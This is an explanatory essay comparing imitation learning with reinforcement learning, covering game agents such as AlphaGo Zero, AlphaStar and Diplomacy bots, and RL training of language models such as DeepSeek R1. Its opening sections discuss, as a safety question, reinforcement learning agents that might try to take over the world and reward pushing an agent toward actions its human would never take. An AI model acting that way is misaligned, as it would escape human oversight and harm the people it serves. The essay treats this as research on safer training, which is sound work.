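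Another participant in the same discussion objected that dangerous reinforcement learning agents may exist before safe imitators capable of doing anything about them. An imitator has to reproduce human values and reasoning accurately, along with many quirks that don't matter, while a reinforcement learning agent needs to model only what helps it reach its goal. Cohen replied that an agent trying to take over the world would also need a good model of human strategic thinking. Christiano's *How common is imitation?* (2016) similarly argues that the trouble with scaling up imitation is that it may "simply stop working", leading developers to replace it or add something else.

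### When reward is added to imitation

The safety argument becomes weaker when an agent also learns from reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies agents with a KL penalty for diverging from a learned imitator of a trusted human. In unfamiliar situations, an imitator that is uncertain what the human would do gives some probability to actions the human would never take, and reward can lead the agent to take them.

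For example, suppose the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes it would have an infinite KL divergence from the human but a divergence of about 4.6 from the imitator, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for diverging from the imitator.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator that asks the human for help when it is uncertain. It considers several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. The paper sums up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

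This closes the loophole in theory, but the exact method needs far too much computation to run, and the human may have to keep answering questions. It also further limits what the AI can achieve, because the rule excludes useful new actions as well as harmful ones. One reader of a summary of the paper on the LessWrong forum objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another suggested that people could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no human would have taken some of the steps towards it.

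### Demonstrators with AI assistants

Christiano proposes overcoming the performance limit by giving the demonstrator better tools. Once Arthur has learned from Hugh, Hugh can use copies of Arthur as assistants and demonstrate something harder. Arthur then learns to imitate Hugh together with his assistants, and the improved Arthur becomes the next assistant. Christiano calls this bootstrapping. In chess, for example, one assistant might evaluate moves while another identifies important considerations, and the expert would demonstrate these jobs as well as the final choice of move.

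Assistance can bring some tasks into the intersection. Hugh can't crawl like Arthur, but he could direct an AI system that does. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests a similar arrangement for video games, with the human telling an AI-controlled character which point to move to. Copies of an imitator can also do more work than one person, and Cohen expected people could run a great many of them, much faster than a human thinks. Meeting halfway seemed to Cohen "the worst of both worlds", or at least no better than plain imitation.

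Whether bootstrapping keeps raising performance depends on how much each round of imitation loses. Suppose Hugh with assistants performs 20% better than the assistants do alone, and the new Arthur retains 90% of that performance. Each round then multiplies Arthur's performance by 1.08, which more than doubles it in ten rounds. If Arthur retains only 80%, the factor is 0.96 and the assistants get worse, until Hugh does better without them. Even in the favourable case, the 20% gain is not guaranteed to continue.

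Bootstrapping doesn't automatically correct a poor method either. If Arthur learned the video game from a human who avoided stars, its copies will help Hugh play well without stars. To discover a method that neither knows, someone has to try unfamiliar options and keep those that lead to good results. Assistants could do this on a large scale, but Christiano acknowledges that in some domains this would amount to standard reinforcement learning with an unnecessary human in the loop.

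The safety argument would also change, because it relied on Hugh being the only player who chose actions for their consequences, and the assistants would now be searching for results as well. Hugh could still inspect their suggestions and refuse to demonstrate the bad ones, but safety would depend on whether he could recognise a harmful plan that he hadn't thought of himself.

Christiano thought bootstrapping could in principle take imitation far beyond human performance, but called this "a big open question". He was less certain about bootstrapping from the intersection of abilities than about his related proposals. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, argued that Christiano's answers to individual objections to the wider plan tended to make other difficulties worse, and that no concrete version of the plan seemed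 to solve all of them at once.

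## Go and StarCraft with and without human games

In games, agents can learn from who wins when they play against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, instead of relying on demonstrations. Some self-play agents started from human games, some were kept close to human play as they trained, and some used no human games. In Go, the strongest program learned without human games. In the video game StarCraft II, agents did far better when a penalty kept them close to human play throughout training.

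### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. Its developers had trained a neural network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used no human games.

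Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training works as follows:

1. Before each move, the program uses the rules of Go to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network.
2. It favours the moves that the simulations tried most often.
3. After the game, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner.
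4. A new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far.

The search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network would on its own, and it improves as the network does, so the network still has a better player to imitate. Zero can find a better move by looking ahead, whereas an agent that copies its own best runs needs a lucky attempt first.

The search also keeps unlikely moves in play. At each point, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

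Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average evaluation after that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. After 1,600 tries, the second term is 0.4c for an untried move with a probability of 1%. For a move with a probability of 50% that the search has already tried 1,000 times, it is only 0.02c. During self-play, the program also mixes random noise into the probabilities for its next move, so the search may try any legal move.

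Silver and colleagues argued that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may impose a ceiling on performance. They cited a 1984 book on expert systems for the ceiling, so the claim motivated their work but still needed evidence from Go. The AI company DeepSeek later made a similar choice with its language model R1-Zero.

### AlphaGo Master's human start

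The best available evidence comes from AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm, search algorithm and type of network as Zero but began by imitating human games. Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Starting point | 3,144 |
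| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Starting point | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Starting point | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | 5,185 |

Zero's 327-point lead over Master corresponds to winning about 87% of games, close to the match result. But Master differed from Zero in more than its human start. It also used handcrafted features, descriptions of the position that people had designed, and rollouts, fast simulated games played to the end to help judge a position. The Zero that won the match had a network of 40 blocks of layers and trained for 40 days, but Silver and colleagues don't give Master's network size or training time. A clean test would train the same program twice for the same length of time and change only whether it started from human games.

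The three programs that started from human games differ by up to 1,714 points, so other design choices matter a great deal. For the same reason, an earlier 100-to-0 win by a smaller version of Zero over AlphaGo Lee is poor evidence about the effect of human data. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games, switching to a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and combining the move and value networks added about 600 more.

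Master's initial training on human games did not keep it near its demonstrators. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. No penalty kept it close to human play after the initial training, so reward and search could change its style. Its loss to Zero is equally consistent with a local optimum inherited from human play, less training, or less useful inputs.

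### Predicting human moves and winning games

Silver and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison between imitation and self-play. They trained a network with Zero's architecture to predict moves in amateur games, then tested it on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 blocks | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% |

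The imitating network predicted human moves better and played better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. Accuracy at imitation is a poor guide to playing strength. The comparison shows a limit of pure imitation, since the imitating network never learned from its own games. It can't show that reinforcement learning starting from that network would have stayed below the same limit.

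The results for predicting who won the professional games are less clear. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the imitating network predicted better, but in their table its error is larger, at 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network of the same size. They also gave outcome prediction only a hundredth of its usual weight when training the imitating network, to prevent overfitting.

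Zero discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours it played a common one most often, but it later played a new variation more. The larger self-play network, which trained for longer, also chose the same moves as professionals slightly more often than the smaller one did. Zero evidently didn't get stuck in human-like play, though it had reached that play through self-play rather than imitation.

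### AlphaStar's lasting anchor

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, usually for about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that used human games in three ways. It was first trained to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. In some training games, the agent also received a description of a human player's strategy, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and earned extra reward for following it.

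To measure the effect of each use, they added them one at a time in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up.

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a lasting KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, which is separate from the one for Go, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot scores 418 and its "elite" bot scores 603. The agent without human data was therefore very weak. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation agent scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, and adding the lasting penalty raised the score by another 380. In this test, the agent moved well beyond its demonstrators' level only with the penalty, and otherwise got stuck near it.

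The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the components and on the ten-billion-step training limit. The choice of opponents may also have favoured agents that knew human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues used agents trained to follow particular strategies and early agents from AlphaStar's full training, which had begun with human data. An agent with an unfamiliar style might rate differently against other opponents, but that can hardly explain a rating below the "very easy" bot's.

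In the full game, the imitating agent ranked above 84% of human players and the final AlphaStar above 99.8%. AlphaStar improved greatly on the demonstrator despite a permanent penalty, as did some of the simulated robots. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), described the agent's strategies and style as "entirely its own". The comparison did not include a weaker penalty late in training, so it is unknown whether that would have made the agent even stronger.

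### How exploration narrows without human games

Vinyals and colleagues use an example to explain why they needed human data. Suppose a StarCraft agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build more. To discover that air units can be better, it would need to build them and control them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen through random exploration.

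DeepMind describes the result as a vicious cycle. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent concentrates on them. It gets less practice with the rest, which then look even less effective.

An imitation penalty can interrupt the cycle. Suppose human players build ground units in 60% of games and air units in 40%. The agent wins 55% of its games with ground units but, for lack of practice, only 40% with air units. If trained on reward alone, it would eventually stop building air units. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy still builds them in 13% of games, because its odds of choosing air units are the human odds of 40 to 60 multiplied by exp(−0.15/0.1).

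If practice raises the win rate with air units to 65%, the agent will build them in 64% of games, by the same formula. The penalty has helped the agent discover the better strategy, but it still shifts the optimum, which now holds the average win rate at about 61% when always building air units would win 65%. Weakening the penalty now would help, but weakening it before the agent had learned to use air units would have removed the reason to practise.

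The penalty can preserve only strategies that people use often enough for the imitating policy to learn them. AlphaStar's developers therefore also trained a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. This rewarded the main agents for keeping or developing strategies that worked against those opponents. The learning rule also included a form of self-imitation.

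### Why the two games may differ

Search probably explains part of the contrast. Zero can simulate the consequences of any move exactly, so its search can reveal that an unlikely move is good before Zero plays it. Without search, Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. AlphaStar did not search. Vinyals and colleagues chose a method without a model of the game because imperfect models make search difficult in StarCraft.

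StarCraft also has far more possible actions at each step, and its games take many more steps. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing, and Zero's training games were capped at 722 moves. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions per game. Apart from its extra rewards for following human strategies, AlphaStar received reward only for the final result, as Zero did. But random moves are enough to finish a game of Go, and they are unlikely to produce a working army in StarCraft.

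Hidden information makes it more valuable to know a wide range of strategies. Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, a StarCraft player usually sees only part of the opponent's forces and must prepare for several plans at once. Strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar's league contained about three million such cycles involving at least one of the agents that looked for weaknesses. An agent that perfects a single strategy may therefore lose to a different strategy that people commonly use.

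None of these features alone makes human games necessary. Dota 2 is also a long video game with hidden information, and OpenAI's agents beat a professional team at it after learning through self-play. But Vinyals and colleagues note that those agents relied on handcrafted rewards and simplified rules, so they still used human knowledge in other ways.

The board game Diplomacy is another counterexample. Players simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and often have more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version, using no human games or extra rewards. Against top human players, DORA averaged 78% of the available score over 26 games, after a correction for chance.

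DORA looked one turn ahead. Completely random orders are almost always useless, so it explored by taking actions that already looked promising and changing the orders of units in one small area of the map. This raised its Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying random orders raised it only to 956. An agent that has exact rules to search with and a good way to propose new actions can sometimes do without demonstrations, even when it has an enormous number of choices.

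### Staying close to human partners

In a two-player contest such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent doesn't need to share its opponent's habits. But the full version of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres and need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves alone. If one player's unit supports another's attack, the support order must match the attack exactly, so allies need the same expectations about who will attack and where.

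The two-control machine is a simple example of this if each control belongs to a different player. If both choose B, they earn 1. But if one player always chooses A, the other earns 0.6 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B, so an agent that has learned to choose B by playing with copies of itself will do badly with this partner.

DORA had this problem in the seven-player game. Equal players would each score 14.3% on average. A single DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while a single SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. When two DORAs from separate training runs were tested, each scored below 8% among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play can settle on different, incompatible ways of playing the same game.

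A follow-up study, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play, with a KL penalty of strength λ that kept every player close to a policy cloned from human games. Its planning method came from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), which found that search close to a human policy could predict human moves in chess and Go better than imitation alone. This search also won more than 85% of games against the imitation policy.

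When Diplodocus plans a move, it models the other players as having any of several values of λ, usually from 0.0001 to 0.1. It usually chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a gain of 0.001 in expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000, compared with only 1.01 at λ = 0.1. Diplodocus therefore predicts that others will play much as people do, but chooses its own move mainly by expected score among the actions it considers.

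The researchers compared agents with the same network architecture in games against a varied group of other agents.

| Agent | Role of human games in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point | 15% |
| BRBot | Models of the other players | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of candidate moves | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Lasting anchor, stronger setting | 28% |
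| Diplodocus-Low | Lasting anchor, weaker setting | 29% |

Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. As in StarCraft, starting from human play helped little on its own, and DNVI drifted away from human play during training. BRBot learned the best response to models that imitate human players, but these models make more serious mistakes than people do. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Diplodocus's advantage partly to its more realistic model of its opponents.

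They also entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who knew that each game included one AI agent but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The Diplodocus agents averaged 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of four points, so the tournament does not show that they were better than the best humans or even BRBot. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

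Human conventions matter even more when players can talk, since an English speaker couldn't understand an agent that invented its own language. Cicero, which plays the version of Diplomacy with negotiation, combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Meta AI (2022), which developed Cicero, explained that cooperation requires predicting what people will do instead of what perfect copies of the agent would do.

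In Diplomacy, the players' scores always add up to 100%, so following human conventions cannot lower their average. But in the two-player version of the control machine, an agent anchored to people who choose A would earn 0.6 and help keep its partners at 0.6, although everyone would earn more by switching to B together.

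## Language models trained on demonstrations and then on reward

Language models start from human writing because random text almost never answers a question, whereas random moves in Go eventually finish a game. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is a policy in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. In pre-training, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of web pages and books. The result, called the base model, is in effect a behavioural clone of the people who wrote those texts.

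Developers then usually train the model in two more stages. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning on questions with worked answers, which may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. It raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the tokens before it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn reward. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code, so nobody has to write out or judge the intermediate reasoning.

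A model can learn format from a few worked answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how developers of web-search agents use a small set of full demonstrations to teach the order of steps and how to call each tool correctly, then switch to training on reward. They warn that training longer on demonstrations teaches the model one particular way of breaking up a question. It also gives the model no practice with its own mistakes.

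The reinforcement learning stage can include a KL penalty, though some developers leave it out. The reference policy is usually the model as it was when that stage began, so it was shaped by both the human texts and the worked answers.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has no critic to estimate values. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

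(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a single right answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no gradient.

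| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that all 16 are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% |

The model therefore learns least from the problems that are hardest for it. Some methods keep sampling answers until one succeeds, but Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) note in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* that this can triple the computation on average.

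A KL penalty still applies when every answer in a group is wrong. If the model has already moved away from the reference, the penalty supplies the only gradient on that question, and that gradient points back towards the reference.

### What DeepSeek gained and lost without worked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later published in *Nature*) describes two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, with GRPO straight after pre-training, without supervised fine-tuning. Its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration, and thought that human answers often leave out the checking and reconsidering that help a model reach a solution. R1-Zero's reward depended only on its final answer and on whether it followed a simple format.

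Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero had still learned from demonstrations in a broader sense. Its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

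R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated between training on worked answers and training with reward. The table shows percentage scores on two mathematics competitions, a graduate-level science test and a test of following instructions.

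| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after a few thousand worked answers | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1 after 800,000 further examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 after its second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

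The finished R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it scores nine points lower on CNMO and four points lower on science. Worked answers may have narrowed its reasoning, as DeepSeek's researchers had feared. However, R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, and the researchers found that this slightly lowered performance. Its first round of reinforcement learning also capped answers at a shorter length than the end of R1-Zero's training did. A clean test would give the same base model the same reinforcement learning with and without the worked answers.

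DeepSeek first trained R1 on worked answers that came mostly from R1-Zero. It kept R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions, and human annotators and another language model rewrote them in a more conversational style. These demonstrations therefore changed how R1 presented its reasoning more than how it solved problems.

### Success within many attempts

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To distinguish these, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

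1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a problem with p = 2%, this is 2% for one attempt and 99.4% for 256.

They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern. The next table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on competition mathematics.

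| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

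With hundreds of attempts, a model can sometimes guess the correct numerical answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, although these samples are tiny. Guessing is also a weaker explanation for programming, where a solution must pass every test.

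The narrowing did not occur with every algorithm. One of the six tested finished about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts, on both training and new problems. The clearest decline came from longer training with GRPO.

Training can narrow a model and still meet its objective. GRPO rewards average success on a single attempt. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that solves every problem 10% of the time gets 0.1. With 256 attempts per problem, the second model solves nearly all of them, while the first still solves only half. Average reward is therefore the wrong measure for a developer who wants a model that can solve as many problems as possible given enough attempts.

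### Why a KL penalty may not preserve variety

Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their main comparison of algorithms. When they added one with β = 0.001, success on the first attempt hardly changed, but success within 128 attempts was much lower. One might have expected the penalty to preserve variety, since it discourages the model from moving away from the varied base model.

Part of the reason may be that the penalty is much smaller for dropping a rare approach than for adopting one. If the reference uses an approach 1% of the time, a model that drops it completely has a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the reference, while a model that always uses it has a divergence of 4.6. This explains why the penalty gives little protection, but not why it made matters worse.

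In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reversed the direction of the penalty. They found that GRPO gradually removes rare uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A general bonus for randomness made training collapse sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words.

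Their method builds a target from the model's own probabilities by dropping every word less than a fiftieth as likely as the most likely word, then rescaling the rest. If the most likely next word has a probability of 95%, the cutoff is 1.9%, so the target keeps "wait" at 3% but drops the irrelevant word "cost" at 1%. The penalty is the KL divergence from this target to the model, which becomes infinite if the model gives "wait" zero probability. It applies only when training is about to lower the probability of an already unlikely word.

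With this protection, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics tests, 2.66 points more than with earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for 3,000 steps without collapsing. The anchor is the model's own current behaviour, so it protects options the model still has but can't restore those it has lost.

### Coverage and practice on easier problems

Yue and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the size of the search space. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so almost any text far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward. The base model makes success possible at first, but it also determines what the learner tries. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) examines the base model's role in exploration in terms of computation.

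Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps in a row. If the base model takes each step with 50% probability, it finds the whole solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. At 10% per step, it finds it once in ten billion. Training that raises the probability of each step from 10% to 50% makes the whole solution almost ten million times as likely.

But low coverage of a complete solution doesn't always put it out of reach. Suppose the training set includes easier problems that need only two of the ten steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves one of these once in 100 attempts, so a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a right answer. If practice on such problems raises every step to 90%, the model can solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time, although the base model would almost never solve it in 1,024 attempts. Ordering training problems by difficulty,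 so that earlier skills can make later successes possible, is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes this side of the dispute.

Because of this possibility, pass@k is weak evidence of what training can reach through a series of smaller improvements. Even with many attempts, it measures only what the base model can sample now. The measure also becomes uninformative if k is too large because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

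### Longer training with a moving reference

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would overtake its base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The training covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. It used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), which NVIDIA's researchers found helped keep the answers varied.

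Their finding seems to contradict Yue and colleagues' test of the penalty. Their own model had already learned to reason from R1's answers, whereas they suggest that removing the penalty suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. The two penalties also differed tenfold in strength, and neither result shows which difference mattered.

As training went on, the penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the model stopped changing. When scores fell or levelled off, the researchers replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser, the part of the training program that sets the size and direction of updates. In one case, performance on programming recovered after a sharp drop. The researchers made both changes at once, and later resets also came with new data or settings, so the size of the effect of replacing the reference policy alone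 is unclear.

In the earlier choice between a demonstrated action worth 0.6 and an alternative worth 1, suppose the alternative has a probability of 1% under the reference and β = 0.2. Training to the penalised optimum then multiplies the alternative's odds by 7.4. A reset helps because it lets the next round of training multiply them by 7.4 again.

| Stage | Probability of the alternative at the end |
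|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 97% |

Four complete stages at β = 0.2 lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05. Repeatedly resetting the reference therefore removes the shift in the optimum, just as annealing the penalty does. The penalty then only limits how quickly the policy can change. DeepSeek used it this way, replacing R1-Zero's reference every 400 updates, so nothing held R1-Zero close to its base model for long. But neither resets nor annealing can restore an option with zero probability or move a model out of a local optimum in the reward.

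NVIDIA's model improved its average score on the first attempt by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains show that training had not reached its limit early. They don't rule out Yue and colleagues' objection, because a model can score higher on the first attempt and still solve fewer problems when given hundreds of attempts.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the current leading ones, so they don't establish a limit for current systems. According to Yan and colleagues, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has brought leading models to gold-medal standard in international competitions, and these models have begun to tackle open research problems.

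An AI system that solves an open problem has gone beyond what people had already worked out, but this doesn't settle the narrower dispute about reinforcement learning. We can't tell from a finished proof how rarely the base model would have found it, or how much of it came from pre-training, reward, or the search the system did while working on the problem.

### Learning from a different teacher

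Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by another model. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on R1's reasoning. The distilled version solved more problems however many attempts the models were given, whereas the advantage from reinforcement learning disappeared as attempts increased. They conclude that distillation can teach a model reasoning patterns it lacked.

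A teacher's answer can contain a step that the student would almost never take by itself, but this advantage shrinks if the teacher closely resembles the student. Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its attempts and succeeds 80% of the time, and uses method B in the other 10% and succeeds 90% of the time. If developers collect its correct answers as demonstrations, 11% of them use B. A model trained to imitate those answers will use B only slightly more often than the original did, although B is the better method. The demonstrations also won't include any third method that the original didn't try.

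Even so, a model's own answers can be useful. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1 and 200,000 examples of other tasks, and the AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%. Filtering the examples removes mistakes and confusing passages, so the model becomes more reliable without necessarily learning a new method.

Yue and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of distillation's benefit comes from the teacher being different from the student, because R1 is also far larger and more accurate. An experiment could isolate the effect of similarity by using several equally accurate teachers whose solutions differ only in how likely the student's policy is to produce them. A very unfamiliar solution would offer more to learn, but the student might fail to reproduce it, as with the robots and drones whose teachers used information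 the students lacked.

### Demonstrations that fade as training proceeds

Demonstrations can also help a model get its first rewards without becoming a lasting target for imitation. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) places two solved examples before some training questions. The model then writes its own answer, and the reward depends only on that answer. The chance of including examples starts at 50% and falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

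On a task that required sorting words alphabetically, examples raised an untrained 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 1.3% to only 8.7%. But this raised the chance of at least one success in a group of eight answers from 10% to 52%, which gave GRPO a success to reinforce more often. After GRPO with examples, the model succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 53% after GRPO without them.

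The examples raised both models' scores on all five reasoning tasks, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. They also helped a model learn Q, a programming language with little public code.

| Training | Valid Q code | Tests passed | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with fading examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

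The model trained with ordinary GRPO mostly learned to write valid code, which is a first step towards passing tests. With examples, the model wrote invalid code more often but solved five times as many problems. The model without examples may have settled on safe programs that didn't solve the problems, but these scores alone don't show whether it was at a local optimum or would have improved with more training.

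With another reinforcement learning algorithm, examples raised success at word sorting from 20% to 67% but lowered success on two of the five tasks, from 10.3% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues think the examples may have suited those two tasks poorly. On the task where they tested it, starting with examples before more than half the questions also worked less well. Fading the examples out of the prompt doesn't remove whatever habits the model learned while they were there.

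Yan and colleagues keep demonstrations in the objective but let their influence weaken by itself. Their method, FEST, uses 128 randomly chosen worked answers and trains the model to prefer each one to an answer it has just written. The weight of this update is

1 / (1 + exp(β(r⁺ − r⁻)))

where r⁺ and r⁻ measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the demonstration and of the model's own answer. At first both are zero and the weight is 0.5. Once β(r⁺ − r⁻) reaches 3, the weight is below 0.05. This prevents the model from memorising a small set of examples.

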